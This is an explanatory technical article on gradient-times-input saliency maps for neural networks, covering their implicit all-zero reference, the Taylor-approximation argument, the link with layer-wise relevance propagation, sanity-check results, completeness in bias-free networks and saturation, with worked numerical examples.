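# Gradient-times-input attribution and its implicit zero baseline

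## What a saliency map reports

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a trained machine-learning model. They give each part of one input a number, called its attribution, which represents that part's share in the output. For a photograph, the attributions have the same layout as the pixels, so people usually view them as a picture, called a saliency map, in which brightness or colour shows the size of each number. The same name also covers pictures of the gradient alone, which show how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and the two kinds are easy to confuse.

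Gradient times input is among the attribution methods that require the least computation. It multiplies each input value by the slope of the output with respect to that value. This amounts to comparing the input with one made entirely of zeros, whether or not the user intends that comparison.

### The score and its slopes

A trained neural network is a function that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. The input can be the pixels of an image, the columns of a table, or the words of a sentence once the model has replaced each word with a list of numbers called a word vector. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers, since every pixel has a value for red, green and blue. The network repeatedly multiplies by weights fixed during training, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero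 and leaves the rest unchanged. A classifier outputs one number per class.

The score is the single number being explained. For a classifier, this is usually the logit, the output for one class before the softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the probability of one class depends on the logits of all the others. Suppose a network with only two classes gives "gazelle" a logit of 5 and "goat" a logit of 3. The probability of gazelle is 0.88. If the goat logit drops to 1, that probability rises to 0.98, although the gazelle logit has not changed. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses logits. Some people explain the probability instead, and the result can differ from an explanation of the logit.

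The input gradient is the list of slopes of one score at one input. Its i-th entry, ∂f/∂x_i, is the rate at which the score f changes as the i-th input value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 150,528 slopes in one backward pass.

A toy network with two inputs and two hidden units shows how:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), f = 3h₁ + 5h₂ + 1

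At the input (2, 1), the forward pass gives h₁ = 3, h₂ = 0 and a score of 10. The backward pass multiplies slopes from the score back to the inputs. The score rises by 3 per unit of h₁, and h₁ rises by 2 per unit of x₁, so this route gives 3 × 2 = 6. The route through h₂ contributes nothing because a tiny change in x₁ leaves that ReLU at zero. For x₂, the same steps give 3 × (−1) = −3. The input gradient is therefore (6, −3), and raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 does raise the score from 10 to 10.6. The gradient can be quite different at another input. At (1, 3), the first unit is off, the second is on, and the gradient is (−5, 5).

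In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues made some of the first saliency maps for deep image classifiers by taking the absolute values of plain gradients.

### How sensitive, or how much?

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still defines a saliency map as the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to each pixel, and describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". The definition is exact, but the description can lead readers to mistake the gradient, which measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in the pixel, for the pixel's contribution to the score.

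*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between slope and contribution with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, using the formula C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so a spare dollar should go into the second investment, however much is already in either. If the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the model predicts $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first and $10,000 from the second. The first investment therefore contributes more even though the second has the larger slope, and either can correctly be ranked as more important, depending on which measure is used.

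The slope depends only on the model and the input, but the contribution also depends on a comparison, which in the example was implicitly with investing nothing. Suppose instead that this investor always keeps $95,000 in the first investment and none in the second, and wants to know what this year's changes achieved. The first investment now accounts for 1.05 × 5,000 = $5,250 and the second for $10,000. The order of the two contributions has reversed, although the model, input and prediction are unchanged.

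The input used for comparison is called the reference input, written x′, or in many papers the baseline. In the example it was first (0, 0) and then (95,000, 0). In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution relative to a reference input as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where a_i is the contribution of x_i to the prediction. They argue that when people blame a cause for something, they compare what happened with a case in which the cause was absent. A farmer who blames frost for a poor harvest, for example, is making a comparison with a frostless spring. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, similarly say that importance in images has a meaning only relative to what counts as missing. The survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, lists the reference under the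 question "Compared to what?"

The analogy with blame raises a problem. The farmer can leave the frostless spring vague, but a network needs a definite number in every position, so somebody has to choose the number that represents "no frost" or "no ball in this corner of the picture". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that considering tiny changes to the input requires no reference value but only describes the effect of tiny changes, whereas asking what happens when a feature is turned off is more natural but requires a reference value that is hard to set.

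The choice of reference can change an attribution map substantially. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues in which a network predicted the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. With zero as the reference, the attributions explained why the network gave 15.4°C instead of 0°C, and they spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850–1880 average as the reference, they explained what made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period, and land and mid-latitude oceans stood out. With 2025 as the reference, which is only 0.3°C warmer than 2022, all the attributions were small. All three references are physically defensible, so the maps can differ this much without any of them being wrong.

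Higgs and colleagues also measured how much slopes and contributions can differ. They trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three coupled equations that weather researchers use as a standard example of chaos. At 500 points they computed plain slopes and attributions from methods with a built-in reference, including gradient times input. The correlations between the slopes and the attributions lay between −0.08 and 0.02. With absolute values, they rose to at most 0.35. A system with three variables is very different from an image classifier, and the size of the gap will vary with the data, but the result is enough to rule out using slopes as a rough substitute for contributions in general, or the reverse.

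### Adding up

Once there is a reference, there is also a total for the contributions to match. An attribution is complete if its numbers sum to the score at the input minus the score at the reference:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

In the investment example with the second reference, the attributions of 5,250 and 10,000 add up to 15,250, which is how much the prediction rose, from 99,750 to 115,000. The two slopes add up to 11.05, which is not a meaningful quantity. Other papers call the same property conservation or summation-to-delta. Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as a sanity check, most useful when someone uses the score as a quantity and not only to pick the top class. Their example is a model that sets insurance premiums, where a customer could reasonably ask which items make up the bill.

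Many different attributions of the same prediction can satisfy completeness. The total depends on the reference, as Kavak and Wachinger point out, so two complete attributions may divide up different amounts. Even for a single reference, completeness is one equation with as many unknowns as there are features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many lists of numbers satisfy it, which is why researchers add further rules to narrow the choice.

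Sarpong and Commey give a simple example. Let the score be x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1), where the score is 1. Against the reference (0, 0), the total is 1, and the splits (½, ½), (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.7) are all complete. A rule that treats the two features alike must produce (½, ½), as integrated gradients does by averaging the slopes along the straight line from reference to input. Against the reference (1, 0), the total is again 1, but x₁ has the same value in the reference and the input, so integrated gradients attributes the whole total to x₂.

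### From numbers to a picture

A colour image has three attributions per pixel, but a saliency map shows only one value per pixel. Some people, including Sundararajan and colleagues, add the three. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value. If a pixel's attributions are +4, −3 and −1, their sum is 0 and their largest absolute value is 4, so the pixel is blank in a map that uses the sum and bright in one that uses the largest absolute value.

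A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and if the brightest shade represents those values, the rest of the map may look almost black. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), a paper on making such maps less noisy, therefore caps the values at the 99th percentile. This makes the map easier to read, but the shades no longer add up to a meaningful total, even where the original values did. A map rescaled to fill the range from 0 to 1 also looks equally vivid whether the total was large or tiny.

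The sign is harder to interpret, partly because it means different things in the two kinds of map. In a gradient map, a negative value means that brightening the pixel would lower the score. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a bright background would have negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, though both are evidence for "ball". They found absolute values clearer on ImageNet photographs, but for handwritten digits, which are always white in their data, positive gradients were evidence for the class. In an attribution map, a negative value means that the pixel lowered the score compared with its reference value, so taking absolute values makes evidence against the class look like evidence for it.

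Discarding the sign of attributions can hide useful information. Sundararajan and colleagues computed attributions for a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina, and drew positive ones in green and negative ones in red. The rims of the lesions were positive and the interiors negative, so the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. A map of absolute values would have highlighted the whole lesion, and a doctor would probably have found it convincing.

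The signs of attributions are not equally reliable on every network. Ancona and colleagues left plain saliency maps out of their comparison because absolute values hide negative evidence. On handwritten digits, they confirmed that such evidence exists by showing that blanking out pixels with negative attributions raised the score. On Inception V3, a much larger image network, all the gradient-based methods they tried were poor at predicting the sign. Dropping a sign that is mostly noise loses little information, which may partly explain why absolute values do well in some tests. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared results with and without signs, and all three gradient-based methods in it performed better without them on every data set.

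The order of the steps also matters. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the values over each region of an image before taking the absolute value, so a region that is half +1 and half −1 gets a value of 0. Taking the absolute value first would give 1. Benchmarks also involve such choices, usually described in a paragraph on normalisation. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares attribution methods on 1,000 images, takes absolute values and rescales every map to the range 0 to 1 before computing any metric, so a method that got every sign wrong would score the same as if it had got them all right.

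## How multiplying the gradient by the input makes zero the reference

Gradient times input turns slopes into contributions with a single multiplication. The attribution of the i-th input value is

a_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

where x is the input to explain and the slope is the one at x. To compute it, the user picks one score, such as the logit for "gazelle", and runs the network forward on the input. Backpropagation then supplies one slope per input value, and the last step multiplies each slope by the value in the same position. The extra cost over a plain gradient map is negligible.

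A model with three features is small enough to check by hand:

f = 4a + 2b + c, at the input a = 0.5, b = 1, c = 1

The score is 5. The slopes are 4, 2 and 1, and the attributions are 2, 2 and 1. Features a and b have equal attributions because a has twice the slope of b but half its value.

The contributions of $105,000 and $10,000 in the investment example are products of the same kind. (Ancona and colleagues print the second as 1,000. This is a slip, since the printed total of 115,000 requires 10,000.)

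Statisticians have long interpreted linear models by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature and sorting the results. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017), a post by the developers of integrated gradients on the blog Unofficial Google Data Science, describes this practice and points out that its implicit baseline is an input with no features. The products add up to the prediction minus the intercept, so they account for the features' entire contribution. In a linear model the gradient consists of the coefficients, so gradient times input gives the same products. But a neural network's gradient changes from one input to the next, so extending the practice to neural networks needs justification.

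### The Taylor estimate

The argument uses a first-order Taylor approximation, which predicts the value of a function at one point from its value and slopes at another, as if the function were straight in between. Starting from the input x, the prediction for the score at a reference input x′ is

f(x′) ≈ f(x) + Σ (x′_i − x_i) × ∂f/∂x_i

and rearranging gives

f(x) − f(x′) ≈ Σ (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i

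The left side is the total that a complete attribution has to divide among the features. The right side has one term per feature, so each term can serve as that feature's attribution. This general form is gradient times difference. Setting x′ to zero turns each term into x_i × ∂f/∂x_i, which is gradient times input.

Nothing in the derivation requires zero. Any other reference would do, and in code the only change is a subtraction before the multiplication. For the three-feature model, three choices give these results:

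| Reference (a, b, c) | Score at the reference | Attribution of a | Attribution of b | Attribution of c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 7 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The model, the input and the slopes are the same in every row, but the contribution of feature a changes. It is first tied for the largest, then zero, and then the only contribution, with a negative sign. The plain product gives only the first row, so someone who computes it may never learn about the others.

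The same estimate works for one feature at a time. Ancona and colleagues compare the gradient methods with occlusion, which replaces a single feature with zero, runs the network again and records how far the score drops. They show that this drop equals x_i times the average slope as the feature goes from zero to its actual value while the other features stay fixed. Gradient times input replaces that average with the slope at the actual value. This takes much less computation, because occlusion needs a separate forward pass for every feature, but the estimate is less accurate the further that slope is from the average.

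### An open assumption that dropped out of sight

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) introduced gradient-times-input in *Not Just A Black Box*, mainly as a comparison for their own method, DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference back through the network. They recommended multiplying the gradient by the input and, in the same sentence, described the result as a first-order Taylor estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero.

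A year later, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, wrote that the product "implicitly uses a reference of all-zeros". They also used gradient times difference in the same paper, in an experiment on simulated DNA. To compare each sequence with the average composition of the background, they subtracted that average from the input before multiplying by the gradient, and noted that "input" should really be called "Δinput" in this case.

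Ancona and colleagues discuss the choice of zero as the reference in an appendix. If a network has no biases and its nonlinear functions all map zero to zero, an all-zero input gives every class a score of zero, so the reference is neutral. They report that the scores are often near zero even in networks with biases, and call the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary".

It is easy to publish a gradient-times-input map without mentioning its zero reference, because computing the product requires only a network, an input and a class. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, find this omission in two well-known methods for image networks. LayerCAM multiplies the values in an inner layer by their gradients, after setting negative gradients to zero, and ODAM applies nearly the same formula to networks that detect objects. The implicit reference in both is an inner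 layer full of zeros. Cui and Fan object that for ODAM nobody can name a definite image that would produce such a layer, so a reader cannot restate the comparison with zero as a comparison between images.

Cui and Fan also write that no one has explored why multiplying a gradient by a value should measure a contribution. That is too strong, since Shrikumar and colleagues had given the Taylor argument ten years earlier, but it is a fair description of the later papers they examined.

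### Is the reference zero, or almost the input itself?

In a post on Unofficial Google Data Science criticising gradient-times-input maps, the developers of integrated gradients describe the reference differently. They write that gradient methods in effect compare the input with "a slight perturbation" of itself, and that this baseline is "too close". For a photograph of a fireboat, the products add up to 0.000046, although the network gave "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, likewise say that gradients, with or without multiplication by the input, capture the network's behaviour only close to the input.

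These descriptions are compatible with the derivation because each fits a different factor of the product. The factor x_i is the input's difference from zero, so a pixel with the value 0 gets an attribution of 0 in every network, however steep the slope. It also reverses the sign when an input value is negative. The slope contains no information about zero. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, describe DeepLIFT as replacing the slope with a ratio of finite differences, (f(x) − f(x⁰)) / (x − x⁰), and note that the ordinary gradient is the limit of this ratio as the reference x⁰ approaches x. In that sense, the slope is a comparison with a reference arbitrarily close to the input.

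A short calculation connects the two readings. Take as the reference a copy of the image that is 1% darker, x′ = 0.99x. Gradient times difference then gives

(x_i − 0.99x_i) × ∂f/∂x_i = 0.01 × x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

This is the gradient-times-input map with every number divided by 100. It closely approximates the effect of moving the input 1% of the way to zero. The undivided product estimates the effect of moving it all the way, on the assumption that the other 99 steps would each have the same effect as the first. The assumption holds in the three-feature model, since darkening everything by 1% lowers the score from 5 to 4.95, and 100 times 0.05 is 5.

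The calculation also shows that the attributions depend on the perturbation's direction, which the phrase "a slight perturbation" doesn't specify. If the perturbation lowered every pixel by the same small amount, the attributions would be proportional to the plain gradient, and black pixels could get large attributions. Only a perturbation that shrinks each value in proportion to its size, moving the input toward zero, leads to gradient times input.

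The more the slopes change between the input and zero, the less the extrapolation can be trusted. The post gives the example of min(x, 5). At x = 8 the function is flat, so gradient times input is 0. That is correct for a 1% reduction in x, but removing x entirely would lower the output by 5. Using the slope at zero instead would give 8 × 1 = 8, which is too much. Cui and Fan treat both calculations as integrated gradients with a single step, one using the slope at the end of the path and the other the slope at the start. The second is the Taylor expansion around the reference, so "first-order Taylor approximation" can refer to either estimate. The two agree for linear models but may differ widely for others.

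The extrapolation seems to do fairly well on small networks. Ancona and colleagues set random groups of pixels to zero and tested how closely the sum of those pixels' attributions tracked the change in the score. For a small handwritten-digit network with tanh nonlinearities, gradient times input behaved more like occlusion than the other gradient-based methods did, which suggests that the slope at the input was close to the average slope. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) found that gradient times input performed about as well as integrated gradients at choosing which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another.

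The fireboat is a much worse case, though the example makes gradient-times-input look somewhat worse than it is. The post explains the class probability p instead of the logit, so softmax multiplies every slope by p(1 − p). For p = 0.999961 this factor is about 0.00004, which accounts for most of the shrinkage.

### The same product under another name

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, appears to involve neither gradients nor a reference. It starts with the whole score at the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each of them fed in. It then repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the input. In the basic rule, the relevance of unit i is

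r_i = Σ_j (a_i × w_ij / z_j) × r_j

where a_i is the output of unit i, w_ij is the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer, z_j is the total that unit j receives, including its bias, and r_j is the relevance of unit j.

The toy network of the previous section illustrates the rule. Its score at the input (2, 1) is 10. The hidden unit h₁ contributes 3 × 3 = 9, h₂ contributes nothing, and the bias contributes 1, so h₁ gets a relevance of 9. The value of h₁ is 3, the sum of 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, so x₁ gets 4/3 of the relevance, or 12, and x₂ gets −1/3 of it, or −3. The gradient at this input was (6, −3), and multiplying it by (2, 1) also gives 12 and −3.

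The agreement is general for networks of this kind, as Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016. One way to see it is to write the relevance of every unit as its output times a multiplier, r_j = a_j × m_j. The rule becomes

r_i = a_i × Σ_j w_ij × (a_j / z_j) × m_j

For a ReLU, a_j / z_j is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, which equals the ReLU's slope in each case. The sum is therefore the rule backpropagation uses to compute gradients. Since the multiplier at the output is 1, the multiplier at each input value is the gradient, and that input value's relevance is gradient times input. This also holds with max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of a group of values, because LRP and backpropagation both propagate back only through that value. In practice, LRP adds a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero, and the match becomes exact as ε approaches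 zero.

A basic LRP map of a ReLU network therefore has a zero reference too, although the method's rules don't specify one. With other nonlinear functions, the two methods differ. Ancona and colleagues prove that ε-LRP always equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the slope of each nonlinear function. For tanh, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, so zero is the reference inside the network as well. A sigmoid equals 0.5 at z = 0, so the ratio becomes very large as z approaches zero. In their experiments with sigmoid networks, the attributions were concentrated on a few features and made little sense.

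The equivalence also does not extend to every method called LRP. Sixt and colleagues count the basic rule as a gradient method but show that several popular variants are not. One variant passes back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a non-negative matrix. A long chain of such multiplications tends towards the same pattern whatever the last layers contain. On the image network VGG-16, this variant's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical for the same picture. Readers therefore need to know which rule produced an LRP map before applying results about gradient times input to it.

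### Do the sharp outlines come from the network or the image?

The product appealed to people early on partly because of how its maps looked. Plain gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots, and in 2016 Shrikumar and colleagues showed examples from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, in which multiplying by the input made the maps much clearer. But the input is itself a clear picture, and Ancona and colleagues remarked that it was uncertain how much of the sharpness came from it.

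Multiplying a white digit on a black background by random numbers, without using a network, shows how serious the problem could be. The background stays at exactly zero and the strokes become a mixture of positive and negative values, so a map of the absolute values shows a speckled but legible digit.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this concern in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputed the maps after each stage. A map that explains what the network has learned ought to change as the learned weights are replaced. On Inception v3, a large network for photographs, they did this in 17 stages. The plain gradient maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back, hardly did, and they judged that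 this method had failed.

The result for gradient times input depended on how the maps were compared. In the map of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and measures of visual similarity stayed high. Rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from least to most important, also stayed high when it used absolute values, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

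In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the training examples. The digit remained clearly visible in these networks' gradient-times-input maps, although many signs changed. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that an analyst relying on visual inspection could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. They attributed the digit's visibility to the structure of the input, which dominates the product especially when most input values are zero.

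The zero reference directly affects these numbers. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the developers of integrated gradients, pointed this out in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier version of the work. They looked at integrated gradients on handwritten digits, with a black image as the reference. About 80% of the pixels in a digit image are black. These pixels equal the reference, so their attribution is zero for any network, trained or random. Two maps that share so many zeros will have a high rank correlation whatever values the remaining pixels have. Sundararajan and Taly showed this effect with lists of random positive numbers. When the lists had zeros in the same half of their positions, the correlation was already above 0.8.

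Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels. The correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, and levelled off at about 0.4. To explain the remaining correlation, they multiplied the same digits by pairs of random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.424, which shows that the shared factor x was enough to produce it. With the signs restored, the correlation was 0. They did not test gradient times input, but it has the same factor and the same zeros, so the same reasoning applies. They noted that they had not shown the attributions to be trustworthy, only that the test had not shown them to be untrustworthy.

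The two papers disagree less than they seem to. When the reference is black, a black pixel contributes nothing, so its attribution must be zero for every network. The outline in such a map shows where the image differs from the reference. Only the signs and relative sizes of the values within the outline can give information about the network, and plotting absolute values removes the signs. The surviving bird is therefore a good reason not to trust a map for looking crisp, but it is weak evidence against the attribution values themselves.

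Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the factor's contribution by computing integrated gradients with and without it. On an Inception network, the maps without the factor looked random from the third stage of randomisation onwards, while those with it still showed the image. The structural similarity index, which measures how alike two pictures look, was almost twice as high with the factor. The numbers come from a handful of images, but the difference is large.

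The effect disappeared for text. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews, the attributions changed as soon as the weights did, with or without the multiplication. Word vectors have no visible shape to carry over, and adding up the attributions within each vector lets positive and negative values cancel. They advise users to compare maps with and without the multiplication, which takes almost no extra computation and shows how much of a map's appearance comes from the input image itself.

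Another response, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), changed the method so that the classes compete for each pixel. For a network trained on random labels, the ordinary product of gradient and input still showed a clear "3", and the competitive version removed it.

Passing the test proves little by itself, however. A method that produced new random noise each time would get an excellent result, because its map would change completely whenever the weights changed. Sarpong and Commey accordingly call such checks necessary but not sufficient. The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic, found that randomising three layers barely changed one method's maps as measured by rank correlation (about 1.00), but the structural similarity index for the same maps was only about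 0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still runs the test, on 565 photographs, but deliberately omits that index.

A better control is to compare the maps with the input as well as with each other. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather model's forecasts with integrated gradients, does this with five sets of random weights. It correlates the trained model's map with the random model's map, and each map with the input. If the random model's map resembles the input as closely as the trained model's map does, the resemblance cannot be evidence of anything the model has learned.

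## When the contributions add up to the change in score

We can check gradient times input by comparing the sum of the products with f(x) − f(0), the change in score that the sum should equal. This takes one extra forward pass, on an input of zeros. The toy network with two hidden units passes the check at the input (2, 1), where its products are 12 and −3. They add up to 9, and the score also rises by 9, from 1 at the zero input to 10.

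The check fails if the first hidden unit has a bias of −2, so that h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 2). At (2, 1) the unit is still on, so the slopes and the products stay the same and the total is still 9. But h₁ is now 1 instead of 3, so the score rises only from 1 to 4, a third of the total of the products.

The constant 1 at the output cancels in the change in score because it is part of both scores. The mismatch comes from the bias of −2 inside a ReLU, which raises the weighted input needed to switch the unit on. The slope at (2, 1) doesn't reflect that shift.

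### Networks without bias terms

The total is always right if scaling the input by a positive factor scales the score by the same factor:

f(αx) = α f(x) for every α > 0

A ReLU network without biases has this property because every layer has it. Doubling the inputs doubles each weighted sum, and doubling a weighted sum doubles its ReLU. Doubling the inputs to convolutions, average pooling and max-pooling also doubles their outputs.

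To get the sum, differentiate both sides with respect to α. The chain rule turns the left side into Σ x_i × ∂f/∂x_i, with the slopes taken at αx, and the right side becomes f(x). Setting α to 1 gives

Σ x_i × ∂f/∂x_i = f(x)

This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. Since such a network has a score of 0 at the zero input, the products are complete.

Differentiating the same equation with respect to x_i instead shows that the slope at αx equals the slope at x. Dimming a photograph switches no ReLU on or off, so the slopes stay the same. Integrated gradients with a zero reference averages the slopes along the line from zero to x. Each input's slope is constant along that line, so the method gives the same attributions as gradient times input.

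If scaling the input by α multiplies the score by αᵏ, the gradient-times-input products add up to k times the score. For example, the function x₁x₂ has k = 2. At (1, 1) its score is 1, but its two products are 1 each and add up to 2. Dividing each product by k gives ½, the same value that integrated gradients assigns to each input from a zero baseline.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved this link and put it to practical use. They wanted to penalise undesirable attributions during training, which means computing attributions at every training step, and integrated gradients is slow for that purpose. They trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases, and measured the average relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients:

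| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients gave very different attributions for networks with biases. Without biases, the attributions differed only by the numerical error in integrated gradients. Removing the biases reduced accuracy slightly, but it helped AlexNet on low-contrast images. When Hesse and colleagues multiplied the images by ever smaller factors, the ordinary AlexNet's accuracy fell sharply, while the bias-free one's stayed the same because all its logits shrink by the same factor and keep their order.

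Hesse and colleagues advise testing whether a particular model needs biases, because a network without them must give every class a score of zero for a zero input.

In some architectures, the contributions may not add up to the change in score even without biases. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) analyses attention heads, which combine information from different words in a Transformer. A head averages vectors, using weights that a softmax computes from the same input. Doubling the input doubles the vectors but also changes the weights, so the score may not double. The total of the gradient-times-input products can change as it passes back through a head, and some heads then count for too much or too little in the explanation.

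Layer normalisation, another standard component of Transformers, can cause a more extreme failure. It rescales a vector to a fixed size, so doubling the vector leaves the output practically unchanged. This is the case k = 0. If the input affects the score only through such a layer, the products add up to almost exactly zero, however high the score is.

### What the biases contribute

For a ReLU network with biases, it is possible to say exactly where the rest of the score comes from. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, treat the biases as additional inputs. Multiplying all inputs and all biases by α multiplies the score by α, so Euler's theorem applies to the longer list:

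f(x) = Σ x_i × ∂f/∂x_i + Σ b_j × ∂f/∂b_j

In the altered toy network, the inputs contribute 9. The score rises by 3 for each unit increase in the hidden bias, so the hidden bias contributes 3 × (−2) = −6. The output bias contributes 1. These contributions add up to the score, 4.

The second sum can be large in practice. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which subtracts a running average from the values in a layer and so acts as an implicit bias. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. They also extended the formula to other nonlinear functions by taking the tangent at the current value and counting its intercept as another bias.

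A bias in a convolutional layer acts at every position of the image, so its shares form a map. Their method, FullGrad, adds these maps to the map of gradient times input to make a picture. Before adding the maps, it takes absolute values and rescales each map to the range 0 to 1, so the values in the picture no longer add up to the score.

The two sums add up to f(x), not to the change from f(0). Srinivas and Fleuret apply their formula to 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the output is 1, and the formula assigns the entire output to the leading constant 1. The total is correct, but setting x to zero would lower the output to 0, so the formula doesn't measure what x contributed. They prefer this assignment because an attribution to x would depend on the choice of reference.

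### How the products go wrong

Functions of a single input can show both ways the total fails. At x = 12, ReLU(x − 10) outputs 2, but its slope is 1, so the product is 12. The relative error is larger just above the threshold. At x = 10.01, the output is 0.01 and the product is 10.01. Both are 0 at x = 9.99, so the attribution changes by about 10 between these two points while the output changes by only 0.01.

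Shrikumar and colleagues found signs of this jump in their experiment with simulated DNA. They inserted motifs, short patterns to which two regulatory proteins bind, and compared how strongly each stretch of DNA matched a motif with the importance it received. With gradient times difference, importance rose suddenly at a match strength of about 7 and hardly differed between matches above that. Some weak matches that had arisen by chance therefore got attributions that were too high.

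Saturation causes the opposite error. A score saturates where it goes flat, as min(x, 5) does above x = 5. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has the same shape but levels off at x = 1. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, although the output has risen by 1 from its value at x = 0.

With one input, occlusion gets this right, because setting x to zero lowers the output by 1. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network with two inputs for which occlusion fails too:

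y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), at the input (1, 1)

Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1 because the other input is enough, but setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. Occlusion and gradient times input both give each input an attribution of 0, although the two inputs together are responsible for the whole output.

An entire network is saturated on the fireboat photograph, whose products added up to almost nothing. In a post on Unofficial Google Data Science, the developers of integrated gradients dimmed the photograph to black in steps and recorded the probability at each brightness. The probability rose steeply as the image brightened from black, then flattened above about 20% brightness. The most important pixels in the dark images were those of the boat and its spout of water, while irrelevant pixels below the bridge stood out in the original. Gradient times input uses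 the slopes at the original brightness, where the probability is hardly changing.

Softmax explains most of the tiny total, as the factor p(1 − p) showed. Explaining the logit instead removes that shrinkage, but the slopes still come from a flat stretch. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, dimmed 30 random ImageNet photographs and found that the logits flattened too, as did the values in the network's inner layers. The probabilities flattened even for images whose final probability was well below 1.

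Sundararajan and colleagues also checked whether the pixels with large gradients mattered to the prediction. In a photograph of a reflex camera, most of these pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability of "reflex camera" slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966. They suspect that the gradients of important features become small only after the network has learned those features well. If so, the most confident predictions would be the hardest to explain with the gradient at the input.

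### Averaging the slopes

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope on the way there from the reference x′:

a_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference x′ to 1 at the input x. Along this line, the score changes at the rate Σ (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i. The integral of this rate from 0 to 1 equals both the total change in score, f(x) − f(x′), and the sum of the attributions, so the attributions are complete.

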